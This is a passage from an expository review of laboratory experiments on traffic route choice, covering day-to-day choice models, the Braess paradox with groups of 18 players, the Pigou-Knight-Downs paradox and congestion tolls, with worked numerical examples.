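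For the Bonn roads, the best-fitting values are θ = 0.0421, η₁ = 0.468 for the main road and η₂ = 0.235 for the side road. Suppose 12 people take the main road today and 4 take the side road.

1. The main road takes 6 + 2 × 12 = 30 units and the side road takes 12 + 3 × 4 = 24.
2. The discounted times are 0.532 × 30 = 15.96 and 0.765 × 24 = 18.36. The side road was 6 units quicker, but the main road now looks better.
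3. The logit rule gives the main road a weight of e^(−0.672) = 0.511 and the side road e^(−0.773) = 0.462. Of those who reconsider, 52.5 per cent pick the main road and 47.5 per cent the side road.
4. A main-road user leaves with probability 0.532 × 0.475 = 0.253, and a side-road user with probability 0.765 × 0.525 = 0.402.
5. On average, 3.0 people leave the main road and 1.6 join it, so tomorrow it has 12 − 3.0 + 1.6 = 10.6 users.

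The formula reaches the observed long-run average in a single day, almost regardless of the starting point. Whether 7 or 14 people take the main road today, it gives 10.6 for tomorrow. Inertia keeps traffic near today's level, while the attraction of the quicker road moves it to the other side of the average, and with these parameter values the two effects almost cancel.

If traffic followed the averages exactly, it would settle at once and stay there. A second paper, *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (Qi, Jia and colleagues, 2023), therefore models each person's choice as a separate random decision. In the example, each of the 12 main-road users leaves with probability 0.253 and each of the 4 side-road users with probability 0.402. Tomorrow's number on the main road then averages 10.6, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The average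 barely depends on today's traffic, so this one-day randomness accounts for nearly all the fluctuation in the model. It is close to the observed standard deviation of 1.95. For scenario 2, the same calculation gives about 1.65, against an observed 1.52. Separate, somewhat random decisions by 16 people are therefore enough to produce the lasting oscillation without a cycle of overreaction.

### How well the model fits, and what it might be hiding

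In the asymmetric two-road scenarios, the model's switching rates were off by 4 to 14 per cent on average, compared with 22 to 28 per cent for a simpler version with the same inertia on all roads and no discounting of travel times. With three routes, the errors were 19 to 29 per cent, against 32 to 42 for the simpler version. A third version, with inertia differing by route but no discounting, did about as well as the full model on two roads and worse on three. Qi and colleagues call the full model the best in every scenario, but in scenario 1, where the roads are identical, the simplest version scores best on their own measure, which penalises extra parameters, as one would expect.

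User equilibrium predicts average traffic well. In the three-route scenarios, its predictions are off by 1 to 3 per cent with nothing fitted to the data, while the full model's are off by 4 to 8 per cent. The full model's advantage is that it predicts movement between routes, which user equilibrium does not.

The leaving rates also do not prove that roads have attractions. If six of 16 people always take the main road and the other ten each toss a coin every day, the main road has 11 users on average, typically including five coin-tossers. Half of those five leave the next day, so the leaving rate is 23 per cent for the main road, compared with 50 per cent for the side road, where everyone tosses a coin. These rates are close to those seen on the Bonn roads after equal times, even though nobody in this group has any inertia. The example ignores travel times and is too simple to be a rival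 theory, but it shows that differences between people can look like a property of the road, and that a model that treats everyone as identical cannot separate the two.

Qi and colleagues suggest that people may like a road whose travel time is predictable, or one with a lot of capacity. Their experiments cannot separate these explanations, because in each network the route that slows most with each extra user also has the most variable travel time and the fewest users.

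### Rival accounts of the same traffic

Several older theories offer competing explanations for such data. The table shows four of them, along with the Tianjin model, applied to 16 people on the Bonn roads.

| Model | Average on main road | Standard deviation | Road changes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 11.1 | 1.84 | 6.8 |
| Stochastic user equilibrium, θ fitted to the average | 10.6 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
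| Indifference band of 6 units | 10, 11 or 12 | 0 once inside the band | 0 once inside the band |
| Tianjin model, fitted to individual choices | 10.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Observed | 10.61 | 1.95 | about 4.8 |

In the stochastic user equilibrium that Daganzo and Sheffi proposed in 1977, travellers misjudge travel times, and the share who take each road equals the share who think it quicker at the resulting times. If 66 per cent take the main road, for example, 66 per cent must think it quicker. Under the logit rule, this equilibrium matches the observed average at a θ of about 0.7, with the main road roughly one unit faster. The theory also predicts about the right amount of fluctuation. But if people make new errors every day, it predicts 50 per cent more road changes than the students made.

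A θ that high works only if travellers respond to long-run average times. If they responded only to the previous day's times, more than 98 per cent of them would choose the side road after a day with 12 people on the main road. A much lower θ would stop these swings, but it would also pull the average towards an even split. To avoid both problems, a model needs either memory or something like the Tianjin attractions.

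Dixit and Denant-Boèmont, whose tests favoured stochastic user equilibrium, also found larger random errors in larger groups and with more complicated travel-time formulas. The size of the error cannot be estimated when both roads are equally likely choices, as in scenario 1, because every θ predicts an even split.

Random error need not move average traffic away from Wardrop equilibrium. *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (2023) describes a learning model in which travellers choose by a logit rule and one class responds a thousand times as strongly as another to its own evaluations of the routes. In simulation, traffic still reaches Wardrop equilibrium, though the classes use different mixtures of routes, so an accurate equilibrium forecast is not evidence that individuals optimise.

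Under bounded rationality, an idea that Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, people look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Transport researchers usually express this as an indifference band, a time saving too small to be worth changing routes for. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* defines the corresponding equilibrium as traffic in which every route in use takes at most a fixed amount longer than the quickest. On the Bonn roads with 16 people, a band of 6 units allows 10, 11 or 12 people on the main road, and the theory does not predict which. *Indifference bands for boundedly rational route switching* used such bands to help explain why drivers did not simply take the shortest path after a new bridge opened.

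The indifference band fits the laboratory data less well. Someone with such a band might stay on a slower road but should never leave a quicker one. In scenario 2, 12 per cent of the first road's users left it after rounds in which it had been 20 units quicker. A fixed band also implies that people stop switching roads once everyone is satisfied, but the switching never stopped.

Zhao and Huang (2016), in *Experiment of boundedly rational route choice behavior*, tested directly whether people satisfice, meaning that they accept a good-enough road instead of seeking the best one. Eighteen graduate students in Beijing played the Bonn game for 30 rounds. Before each choice, they wrote down the time they expected on each road and the longest time they would accept. The main road averaged 12 users, the equilibrium number, and the numbers fluctuated until the end. Zhao and Huang conclude that people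 do satisfice.

Their published records for three participants support this only in part. In 82 of the 90 choices, the participant took the road they expected to be quicker, as a rational person with imperfect forecasts would. In the other eight, seven of them by the same person, the participant took the road they expected to be slower, each time within the limit they had called acceptable. Zhao and Huang overlook these exceptions and write that all three always chose the road they expected to be quicker. The exceptions are weak evidence for satisficing, and mistaken forecasts explain most of the movement equally well. Zhao and Huang also reject stochastic user equilibrium because the symmetric mixed equilibrium overstates fluctuation, but these are different theories, since players in a mixed equilibrium don't make the errors that stochastic user equilibrium assumes.

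Reinforcement-learning models, such as the payoff-sum model from Bonn, derive traffic from each person's history. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) traces them to Bush and Mosteller's learning experiments in 1955. A later version by Camerer and Ho combines past rewards with beliefs about what others will do. Players in the payoff-sum model become less alike as they gain experience, whereas those in the Tianjin model are identical and remember only one day. It would therefore be informative to compare how well the two models predict individual choices, but Qi and colleagues tested theirs only against reduced versions of itself.

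A longer experiment casts doubt on models without randomness. Ye, Xiao and Yang (2018), in *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment*, had 268 people, most of them students, choose among three routes by phone once a day for 26 days. Traffic swung less and less, and the researchers stopped the experiment when it was near equilibrium. They fitted five models in which today's traffic and travel times fully determine tomorrow's traffic. None reproduced the observed path when run from the first day, but they did better at forecasting one day ahead, where each model's predicted moves were positively related to the real ones. Larger differences in travel time moved more people, but less than proportionally.

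### Can a model fitted to one network predict another?

Qi and colleagues estimated new parameters for every scenario, which gives the model enough freedom to fit many patterns. They also fitted it to a random three quarters of the data and predicted the rest, and errors rose only modestly. This shows that the model was not simply fitting noise, but it doesn't show that the model would work on a new road, because both parts of the data came from the same scenario.

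A harder test is to apply their published parameters to the Bonn experiment. With the values from scenario 1, which had two identical roads, the model predicts 9.4 people on the main Bonn road. The students averaged 10.6, and the user equilibrium, which needs no earlier data, predicts 10.8. With the values from scenario 3, whose roads are nearly the same as Bonn's, the model also predicts 10.8. The model thus carries over to a similar network but not to a different one, because it can't predict how attractive an unfamiliar road will be. Qi and colleagues propose tying attraction to measurable features such as capacity, but they leave this to future work.

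Sensitivity to travel time, θ, also does not carry over consistently from one scenario to another. When all travel times double, θ should stay the same if people respond to absolute differences in travel time, and halve if they respond to proportional ones. It roughly halved between scenarios 5 and 4, from 0.042 to 0.020, but fell by only a fifth between scenarios 3 and 2.

Predicting the choices of new people on familiar roads is easier. The model was fitted to the 16-person Tianjin groups. Applied unchanged to Bonn's groups of 18, it predicts an average of 6.1 people on the side road, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and 5.4 road changes a round. The Bonn groups with public feedback averaged 6.06 people on the side road, a standard deviation of 1.67 and 4.27 changes a round. The model therefore predicts the average accurately, but slightly overestimates the fluctuation and predicts about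 a quarter too many changes.

Qi and colleagues instead refitted the model to the distribution of traffic in one Bonn session, and report an accurate match. The refit gave a θ of 0.349, about eight times the value for the same roads in Tianjin, and much higher attractions. But matching the totals made the model worse at describing individuals. The new parameters imply only about 2.4 road changes a round, well below the 3.67 in the Bonn group that switched least.

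The most recent test, Wu, Yin and colleagues' *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026), reanalysed an experiment that varied what travellers knew. The experiment came from Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues' *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*. One link in the network had a cost of 1 on four days out of five and 20 on the fifth. In Wu and colleagues' model, travellers move their estimate of each route's cost a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest cost, then choose by a logit rule. When participants had to commit to a route before setting out, most of the daily variation stayed within the model's predicted range, although Wu and colleagues tested the model on the same data they had used to fit it. The fit improved when they added an initial bias against the route containing the risky link.

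In the second part of the experiment, participants learned the state of that link on the way and could still change course. Wu and colleagues refitted the model, but it still left much of the variation unexplained, especially on days when the risky link had a high travel cost. Refitting could not solve the problem because the model updates only between days, and participants were now also making decisions during the day. Few researchers have run tests of this kind. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models that learn travel behaviour from data, finds especially limited evidence on responses to real interventions, congestion that travellers cause themselves and transfer between networks.

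## Adding a link that makes everyone slower: the Braess experiments

In Bonn and Tianjin, total travel time at the user equilibrium was within 1 per cent of the system optimum, so the students' choices gave almost no evidence about their motives. The gap is much larger in a network that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. He showed that adding a road can increase every driver's travel time at equilibrium, even though nobody has to use it. *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested this Braess paradox on groups of 18 students, who played on a network with and without the extra road.

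### Eighteen players and a free link

Every player travels from O to D through either A or B. On the upper route, through A, the segment from O to A costs each player 10 units times the number of players using it, and the segment from A to D always costs 210. On the lower route, through B, the segment from O to B always costs 210, and the segment from B to D costs 10 times the number of players using it. With nine players on each route, every trip costs 90 + 210 = 300. Switching routes would raise a player's cost to 310, so the even split is a user equilibrium.

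Adding a free one-way link from A to B creates a third route, O–A–B–D, which uses both congestible segments and avoids both fixed-cost ones. The first player to take it pays only 190, but once all 18 players do, each congestible segment costs 180 and every trip costs 360.

| Players on the link route | Players on each old route | Cost of the link route | Cost of the old routes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
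| 0 | 9 | 190 for the first to try it | 300 | 5,400 |
| 2 (system optimum) | 8 | 200 | 310 | 5,360 |
| 4 (system optimum) | 7 | 220 | 320 | 5,360 |
| 10 | 4 | 280 | 350 | 5,600 |
| 18 (user equilibrium) | 0 | 360 | 390 for anyone who goes back | 6,480 |

The link route costs less than either old route whatever the other players do. It shares its first segment with the upper route, but then uses the segment from B to D, which costs at most 180 even with all 18 players on it, while the upper route's last segment costs 210. The same comparison applies to the lower route, except that the shared segment comes last. The link route therefore always costs at least 30 units less, which makes it strictly dominant. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, where language models play this game, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) call the link route only weakly dominant, which would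 allow ties, but no ties are possible with 18 players.

Unlike in Bonn, where the better road depended on how many others chose it, a selfish player in this game has one best choice whatever the others do. But everyone is worse off when they all make it. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) points out the resemblance to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it.

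The resemblance isn't exact, because a few players use the link at the system optimum. If *a* players use the segment from O to A and *b* use the one from B to D, the total cost is 7,560 + 10*a*² − 210*a* + 10*b*² − 210*b*. This is lowest when *a* and *b* are each 10 or 11, which means that two, three or four players take the link, and the total is 5,360, or about 298 per player. User equilibrium costs 21 per cent more than the system optimum, a gap roughly a hundred times the one in Bonn. Keeping everyone off the link would still achieve most of the possible saving, since an even split over the old routes costs only 40 units more than the optimum.

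### Six groups, with the link added or removed

In their first experiment, Rapoport and colleagues divided 108 participants into six groups. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, while the other three played in the opposite order. After each round, players learned how many people had taken each route and their own earnings.

Without the link, the two routes averaged 9.02 and 8.98 users, almost exactly the equilibrium numbers. This is weak evidence for equilibrium behaviour, because players choosing by coin toss would produce the same averages. The results with the link are more informative. Over the 40 rounds, an average of 14.82 players took the link route, 1.72 the upper route and 1.47 the lower. The number on the link route rose slowly, and *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007)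 reports that by round 40 every player in all six groups was using it.

*Braess paradox in a network with stochastic dynamics and fixed strategies* (2018) notes that players in the laboratory network kept changing routes without the link, but that the changes seemed to die out once it was there. This fits the incentives, because the best route depends on what the other 17 players do only when there is no link.

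Each player received 420 units per round and kept what was left after paying for the trip. At equilibrium, opening the link raises the cost of the trip by a fifth, from 300 units to 360, and halves earnings from 120 units to 60. The percentage drop in earnings is so large partly because the allowance is small. With an allowance of 1,000 units, the same 60-unit loss would have reduced earnings by 9 per cent.

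The students lost slightly less than that over the whole session, because they took so long to reach the equilibrium. The average numbers of players on the three routes imply an average cost of 336 units per trip with the link, and the true figure is somewhat higher because fluctuations in those numbers add to the cost. The paradox grew stronger over the session as the remaining players moved to the link, and Rapoport and colleagues reject the idea that it is a minor curiosity that fades as people get used to the network.

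The order in which groups played the networks made no detectable difference. Groups that began without the link ended up using it like the others, even though they had just paid about 300 per trip for 40 rounds and knew they could keep that better outcome by ignoring the link. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of order. With three groups in each order, a rank test that treats groups as the unit cannot reach the 5 per cent level even if every group in one order outperforms every group in the other.

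Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan, in eight groups of 18. Each group played 40 rounds without the link, 40 with it and 40 without it again. The allowance was 400 units, so equilibrium earnings were 100 without the link and 40 with it. Average earnings fell from about 95 to 52 when the link opened and returned to about 96 when it closed. All 144 participants earned less with the link than before it opened.

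The first of these figures is almost exactly what the 18 people would have earned by tossing coins to choose between the two old routes. Random fluctuation in the number on each route would have lowered their average earnings by 5 units each, to 95.

### A richer network, with a weaker result

The second experiment by Rapoport and colleagues started with three separate routes and added two links, which made five routes. At equilibrium, nine players take each of the two new routes and nobody takes the old ones. The best outcome for the group is an even split over the three old routes. Because the first experiment had converged slowly, six groups played 80 rounds on each network.

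Without the links, all six groups approached the equilibrium. With them, only about two thirds of the players were using the two new routes by the end, and the rest were still spread evenly over the three old ones. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak (2022), in *Strategic Decisions in Directed Networks*, a collection of these and related experiments, suggest that the remaining third may have understood what was best for the group and kept to it, or that 80 rounds were too few to reach equilibrium.

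The structure of the game is also a reason to expect a weaker result. In equilibrium, players use both new routes, so neither route can be strictly dominant. Players had to find a good route and also watch how crowded it was, as in Bonn. The even spread over the old routes doesn't show why players took them, since public-spirited players and players choosing at random would both produce it. Random choice alone is an unlikely explanation, though. Someone who picks among five routes at random takes an old one three times in five, so more than half of the players would have had to be choosing at random after 80 rounds.

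Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, also observed the paradox on a network with six routes, whether players learned about all routes or only their own, so it is not confined to the smallest network that can produce it. They cite a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that, in random networks with linear costs, the probability that removing some route would speed up traffic approaches 1 as the network grows. They describe the evidence from real cities as mostly anecdotal.

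### Ten, twenty or forty players

Whether the link does harm depends on how many people travel. In *Navigating congested networks with variable demand* (2006), Rapoport, Mak and Zwick kept the costs of the 18-player network and changed only the number of players.

| Group size | Cost with an even split over the old routes | Cost at equilibrium with the link | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
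| 10 | 260 | 200 | All 24 groups moved quickly to the link route |
| 20 | 310 | 400 | All 12 groups moved to the link route, more slowly |
| 40 | 410 | 410 to 420 | About 90 per cent of players avoided the link route |

With ten players, the congestible segments never cost more than 100, so the link helps everybody, and all ten taking it is both the equilibrium and the system optimum. With 40 players, the congestible segments are so busy that at equilibrium at most two people take the link, and it raises costs by no more than about 2 per cent. In practice, about four people took it.

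Individual and group interests conflicted only in the groups of 20. Splitting evenly over the old routes would have doubled these players' earnings, from 90 units a round to 180, but all twelve groups ended up on the link. The results for 10 and 40 players show that people were not simply attracted to a new or free road, because they used the link heavily when doing so earned them more and mostly avoided it when it didn't.

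### Were the slow groups learning, confused or trying to cooperate?

The first experiment took 40 rounds to reach equilibrium. It would have done so in round one if everyone had understood the game and cared only about their own earnings. Some of the players who avoided the link before then may not have understood the game, and others may have been trying to lead the group to a better outcome.

A completely confused group can earn almost as much as a highly cooperative one. If all 18 players chose among the three routes at random, the average trip would cost about 304 units, within about 2 per cent of the system optimum. So when groups earn more in early rounds than they would at equilibrium, as those of Aoki and colleagues did, the players may not be cooperating, but may only have yet to learn which route is best for themselves.

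The votes that Aoki and colleagues held are more informative. Before the link opened, they asked players which network they would prefer. In the control groups, 20 of 36 wanted the link. After 40 rounds with it, one did. Many people evidently failed to foresee the paradox, so there was real confusion at the start. By the end they had seen that the link made them worse off, and most were still using it. That is how self-interested people in a dilemma would behave, and it would be odd behaviour from people who were merely confused. The vote doesn't show that they had worked out why the link was individually better, only that they knew what it had done to their earnings. (Players whom the experimenters had asked both to choose the link and to pay for it gave it up less readily. Six of those 36 still wanted it.)

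Ordinary learning could explain the slow pace, without players trying to cooperate. Goodyear and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms on the same network, with 18 simulated players and 40 rounds. The algorithms shift towards routes that have earned more and ignore other players' earnings. They put an average of 13.8 and 13.9 players on the link route, compared with 14.8 in the human groups. The speed of such algorithms depends on their settings, but the comparison shows that an average of about three people staying off the link is not evidence of cooperation.

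Inability to coordinate is a poor explanation. Avoiding the link takes little coordination: if 18 people ignored it and chose between the old routes by coin toss, their average cost would be only 305. In *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, Mak, Seale and colleagues (2018) tested a network with a shared route, like a carpool, that became cheaper as more people joined. Before they added a link, nine of ten sessions settled on the arrangement that was best for the group, which was also an equilibrium. After they added it, many players left for the new route and average costs rose by 37 per cent. The groups had shown that they could coordinate, but they stopped doing so once players could reduce their own costs by leaving.

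A few people do seem to have avoided the link on purpose. In one of the Japanese conditions, earnings stayed noticeably above equilibrium, with a median of 65 units in the last 20 rounds. Aoki and colleagues attribute this mostly to a single participant who consistently avoided the link. But one such person can raise everyone else's earnings by only 10 units, from 40 to 50, so others must have avoided it as well. Gisches and Rapoport found a similar minority. In the last ten rounds of the groups with full feedback, 43 of 90 players never used an old route and another 17 did so at most twice, so the other 30 made most of the old-route choices. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that these players may have been signalling to the others to follow them.

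Nobody asked the participants why they chose their routes. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak explain that they deliberately collected only choices, with no questionnaires or measures of concern for fairness, because they distrust subjective data. An experiment that replaced the other 17 players with computers would help distinguish people who avoid the link to help others from people who are confused. The first group would no longer have a reason to avoid it, while the second would go on making the same mistakes.

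Comparing groups of 10 and 20 is an imperfect substitute because their incentives to learn differ. The link route is dominant in both, but only the larger groups had a reason to resist it, and they converged more slowly. With 10 players, the link route is always at least 110 units cheaper than the old ones. With 20, the advantage shrinks to 10 units as the others move onto it, so players who learned only from their own earnings would also take longer to converge.

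### How much selfishness does the result require?

Because that advantage is so small, the 20-player result tells us more about motives. Once everyone is on the link route, a trip costs 400. A player who goes back to an old route pays 410, which is 10 units more, but saves the other 19 players 10 units each, or 190 in total. Anyone who understood this and cared about a stranger's costs even a tenth as much as their own would have left the link, yet all twelve groups converged on it. In the 18-player game, going back cost a player more, 30 units, and saved the others 170.

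This is good evidence against unconditional altruism, at least among players who could see the consequences. It is weaker evidence about people who are willing to cooperate if others do. In a group of 20, the helper pays 410 while the rest pay 390, and a person who dislikes being taken advantage of may refuse to help without being selfish in the ordinary sense.

Such people would need many others to join them. In the 18-player game, if eight players left the link together and divided evenly between the old routes, each would pay 350, which is 10 less than at equilibrium. The ten who stayed would pay 280. If only six left, they would gain nothing. As more people leave, the remaining players also have more to lose by joining them, because the congestible segments get cheaper. A few volunteers would therefore lose money every round while others profited.

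The experimental setting also encourages selfish choices. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) notes that these laboratory games are designed to make minimising travel time the only objective, whereas drivers' motives on real roads are unknown. The participants were strangers who sat in separate cubicles, could not talk, and were paid based only on their own costs.

### A known ending and a large group

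If the game had no fixed end, 18 selfish players could all stay off the link by threatening to go back to it for good as soon as anyone used it. A player who used it would save 110 units once but lose 60 in every later round, so no one would expect to gain by cheating if the chance of another round were always at least 65 per cent.

If players know which round is last, backward induction rules out this arrangement. Groups in Hartman's bridge game could in theory have avoided this problem because they had more than one equilibrium to use as a reward near the end, but here each round has only one. Goodyear and colleagues note that with a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium that holds at every stage is for all players to take the link every round.

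Gisches and Rapoport point out that experiments on the repeated two-person Prisoner's Dilemma do not support the prediction that players always defect. They attribute the difference to group size, arguing that altruism, reciprocity and punishment affect play between two people but not among 18.

The argument is convincing for reciprocity and punishment. In a pair, a player can retaliate against a betrayal and the other will know why. In a group of 18, a player who returns to the link to punish one offender also raises costs for innocent players, and the offender may not notice. The argument is weaker for altruism, because one person's sacrifice helps more people in a larger group, and at the 20-player equilibrium it benefits 19 others.

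The research that Rapoport, Gisches and Mak review supports the idea that the number of players matters. In pairs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, cooperation usually declined for the first 20 to 40 rounds and then recovered. With more than two players, it declined early and generally gave way to mutual defection. The 40-round Braess sessions may therefore have ended just when cooperation would have begun to recover. Gisches and Rapoport concede that their groups may have been too large, or their sessions too short, for efficient routes to emerge. The 80-round sessions of the second experiment do not settle this, because the minority on the old routes could have been cooperating or still learning.

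In a later experiment, published in 2014, Rapoport, Gisches and Mak reduced the number of decision-makers without reducing the traffic. On the five-route network, four players controlled fleets of eight, five, three and two vehicles, which they could divide freely among the routes. Over 50 rounds the fleets approached equilibrium but never quite reached it, and the paradox appeared again. Having only four players therefore did not guarantee cooperation. However, their unequal fleets made it hard to define a fair share of the better routes, a problem that players with one vehicle each do not have.

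## Improving a road and charging for it: the Pigou network and tolls

A new link makes every driver slower in the Braess network, but in a simpler network an improvement leaves travel times unchanged. When drivers choose between a road that slows with traffic and one that always takes the same time, improving the first road attracts drivers from the second until the gain is gone. This is the Pigou-Knight-Downs paradox, named after the economists A. C. Pigou and Frank Knight, who disagreed about such a pair of roads in the 1920s, and Anthony Downs, who wrote about peak-hour expressways in 1962.

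### Why a faster bridge saves no time

Hartman's bridge game uses this network. The highway always takes 20 minutes, and the bridge takes 9 minutes plus one for each driver who uses it, so at equilibrium 11 of the 18 drivers use the bridge and every trip takes 20 minutes.

Suppose engineers cut four minutes from the bridge route, so that it takes 5 minutes plus one minute per user. On the first morning, the same eleven drivers use the bridge and take 16 minutes each, saving 44 minutes between them. But the bridge is now quicker than the highway, so highway drivers start switching to it.

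| Driver who moves to the bridge | New time on the bridge | Minutes the driver saves | Minutes added to others' trips | Net loss to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Second | 18 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Third | 19 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Fourth | 20 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The losses add up to 44 minutes, exactly what the engineers had saved. (The fourth driver gains nothing by moving, so traffic could also stop at fourteen, which would preserve 14 of the 44 minutes.)

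The faster bridge lowers the group's best possible total from 330 minutes to 304, which is reached when seven or eight people use the bridge. The equilibrium total stays at 360, so the improvement doubles the percentage by which it exceeds the optimum, from 9 to 18 per cent.

The paradox holds only while somebody still uses the highway, so a large enough improvement to the bridge avoids it. If a second lane halved the delay each user causes, it would take 22 drivers to raise the bridge's travel time to 20 minutes. There are only 18, so all of them would take the bridge and arrive in 18 minutes.

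The paradox also depends on the highway's fixed travel time. If each additional user slows one road by *b*₁ minutes and another by *b*₂, cutting one minute from the first road's travel time lowers the equilibrium time on both by *b*₂/(*b*₁ + *b*₂) minutes, as long as both stay in use. When the second road is the highway, *b*₂ is zero, so the cut saves no time. When the second road can also get congested, drivers who leave it speed it up for those who remain, so everyone saves some time. On the Bonn roads, where every trip takes 30 units at equilibrium, cutting 5 units from the main road would reduce that to 27. The same cut to the side road, which slows more with each user, would reduce it only to 28.

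### The paradox in the laboratory

In *Network architecture and traffic flows*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009) showed that the Pigou-Knight-Downs paradox is a special case of a more general property of network changes, which they call the "least congestible route" principle, and that the Braess paradox is a special case of another, the "size" principle. They then improved networks in the laboratory to see how traffic would respond.

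People changed routes after both kinds of improvement. In networks based on the Pigou-Knight-Downs paradox, the improvement raised earnings at first, but the route changes then reduced the gain. In networks based on the Braess paradox, the route changes reinforced the predicted fall in earnings.

An improved road in a Pigou network, unlike the link in the 18-player Braess game, is better only until enough people have moved to it, so players have to respond to traffic. The improvement also creates a conflict of interests. In the bridge example, the first driver to move saves 3 minutes but adds a total of 11 minutes to the other drivers' journeys. If everyone had given others' delays even a third of the weight they gave their own, nobody would have moved and the early gain would have lasted.

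Traffic was close to equilibrium overall, but Morgan and colleagues also found systematic deviations. A simple reinforcement-learning model, based on the same principle as the payoff-sum model from Bonn, reproduced the qualitative pattern. As in Bonn, participants received no exact description of the costs.

Learning of this kind can keep traffic away from equilibrium for a long time. The learners start by choosing more or less at random, and as the routes' payoffs converge, experience gives them less reason to prefer one. Reproducing the pattern of the deviations is a weaker result than predicting their size, but it shows that the deviations need not reflect any concern for other travellers.

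### The toll that makes selfish choices efficient

If improving the bridge doesn't help, charging for it might. With *Q* people on the original bridge, the group's total travel time is

*Q*(9 + *Q*) + 20(18 − *Q*) = *Q*² − 11*Q* + 360.

Total travel time is lowest at *Q* = 5.5, half the equilibrium number, with five and six users tied for the best whole number. At 5.5 users the bridge takes 14.5 minutes, 5.5 minutes less than the highway, so a toll worth 5.5 minutes would cancel the bridge's advantage at that number of users. Participants lost 10 points per minute of travel, so the toll is 55 points.

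The same number follows from the delay that drivers impose on others but ignore. Each person on the bridge adds a minute to every other user's trip, for a total of about 5.5 minutes at the optimum. The toll makes drivers pay for that delay, so they take it into account even if they care only about their own costs.

If a highway takes *t* minutes, a bridge takes *a* + *bQ* minutes when *Q* people use it, and travellers value a minute at *V*, Hartman's equations give an optimal *Q* of (*t* − *a*)/(2*b*) and an optimal toll of *V*(*t* − *a*)/2. The toll doesn't depend on *b*, so widening the bridge, which lowers *b*, would leave the optimal toll unchanged as long as some people still used the highway.

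Knight argued in 1924 that a private owner of the congested road would charge the efficient toll without any government order. In the bridge game, an owner who wants *Q* people on the bridge can charge each of them the equivalent of 11 − *Q* minutes. The revenue, *Q*(11 − *Q*), equals the total time that the group saves compared with everyone taking 20 minutes, so both are highest at *Q* = 5.5. The owner collects the whole benefit, and drivers are no better off unless they get some of the money back.

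### Eighteen drivers and a 60-point toll

After 20 rounds without a toll, Hartman's ten groups played 20 more with a bridge toll of 60 points, equivalent to 6 minutes. With five people on the bridge, crossing takes 14 minutes, so the time and toll together equal the 20 minutes the highway takes.

| | Without toll | With toll |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge users at equilibrium | 11 | 5 |
| Average number of bridge users | 10.88 | 5.65 |
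| Standard deviation | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Average travel time, minutes | 20.20 | 18.51 |
| Rounds at the system optimum | 2% | 48.5% |
| Road changes per group in 20 rounds | 114 | 81 |

Bridge traffic fell in all ten groups, by between 4.35 and 5.85 people. Choosing by coin toss would have put an average of nine people on the bridge, so it can't explain the result with the toll either. The average trip with the toll took only 1 per cent longer than the shortest possible average, and fluctuation accounts for nearly all of that difference.

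Every group averaged slightly more than five people on the bridge. Hartman attributes this to a slow start, and in one group 13, 8, 7 and 7 people did cross in the first four toll rounds. Occasional mistakes would also raise the average, since they move the number towards nine. The excess reduced efficiency only a little, because six people on the bridge is as efficient as five.

The toll always came second, so the comparison mixes the toll's effect with the effect of experience. But experience alone is unlikely to explain why traffic on the bridge halved after about eleven people a round had used it for 20 rounds.

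The participants gained nothing, since their average trip cost about 204 points including tolls, compared with 202 before. Hartman treats the toll as a transfer that a government could refund, in which case travellers would gain from the saved time.

### People whose time is worth different amounts

In that experiment, a minute was worth the same to everyone. When people value time differently, a toll can also determine who gets the quicker road. Without a toll, everyone would take whichever road is quicker, however much they value time.

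Suppose a minute is worth 15 points to nine of the players and 5 points to the other nine. With five people on the bridge, each saves 6 minutes, which is worth 90 points to someone in the first group and 30 to someone in the second. At a toll of 80 points, only people in the first group would pay. The time saved by the five users would then be worth 450 points, compared with an average of 300 if the five were chosen at random.

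Hartman's dissertation, *Essays on Congestion Economics* (2007), includes an experiment in which travel time was assigned a higher value for some participants than for others. The more these values differed, the less the number of people on each route fluctuated. Sorting by value of time would have this effect, because most people would have one clearly better route, whereas identical players at equilibrium have little reason to prefer either. But the steadier numbers are only indirect evidence of efficient sorting, because they don't show whether the people on the bridge were those who valued time most.

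Another design in the dissertation used real waiting. Participants had to stay in the laboratory longer after the experiment if their simulated trips had been slow, and they could pay a toll to shorten the wait. Results varied widely between groups, probably because the mix of patient and impatient people differed. Efficiency is harder to judge in this design because the experimenter no longer sets the value of each person's time.

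Income may be a poor guide to that value. In *A Route Choice Experiment Involving Monetary Payouts and Actual Waiting Times*, Hartman (2006) found that some students would rather lose money and others would rather lose time. Hartman also found evidence that students from poorer families who had jobs took the congested route more often when the waiting was real, perhaps because they had less time to spare.

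### A toll that makes congestion worse

In *Route choice in the presence of a toll road*, Knorr, Chmura and Schreckenberg (2014) put the toll on the road with more capacity. Each user of that road faced a cost of 30 units plus one for every user on it, while each user of the free main road faced a cost of three units for every user on it. They ran three versions of the experiment, each with six groups of 18 people, mostly students, who chose a road 50 times. As in Bonn, participants knew which road was cheaper when both had the same number of users, but not the cost formulas.

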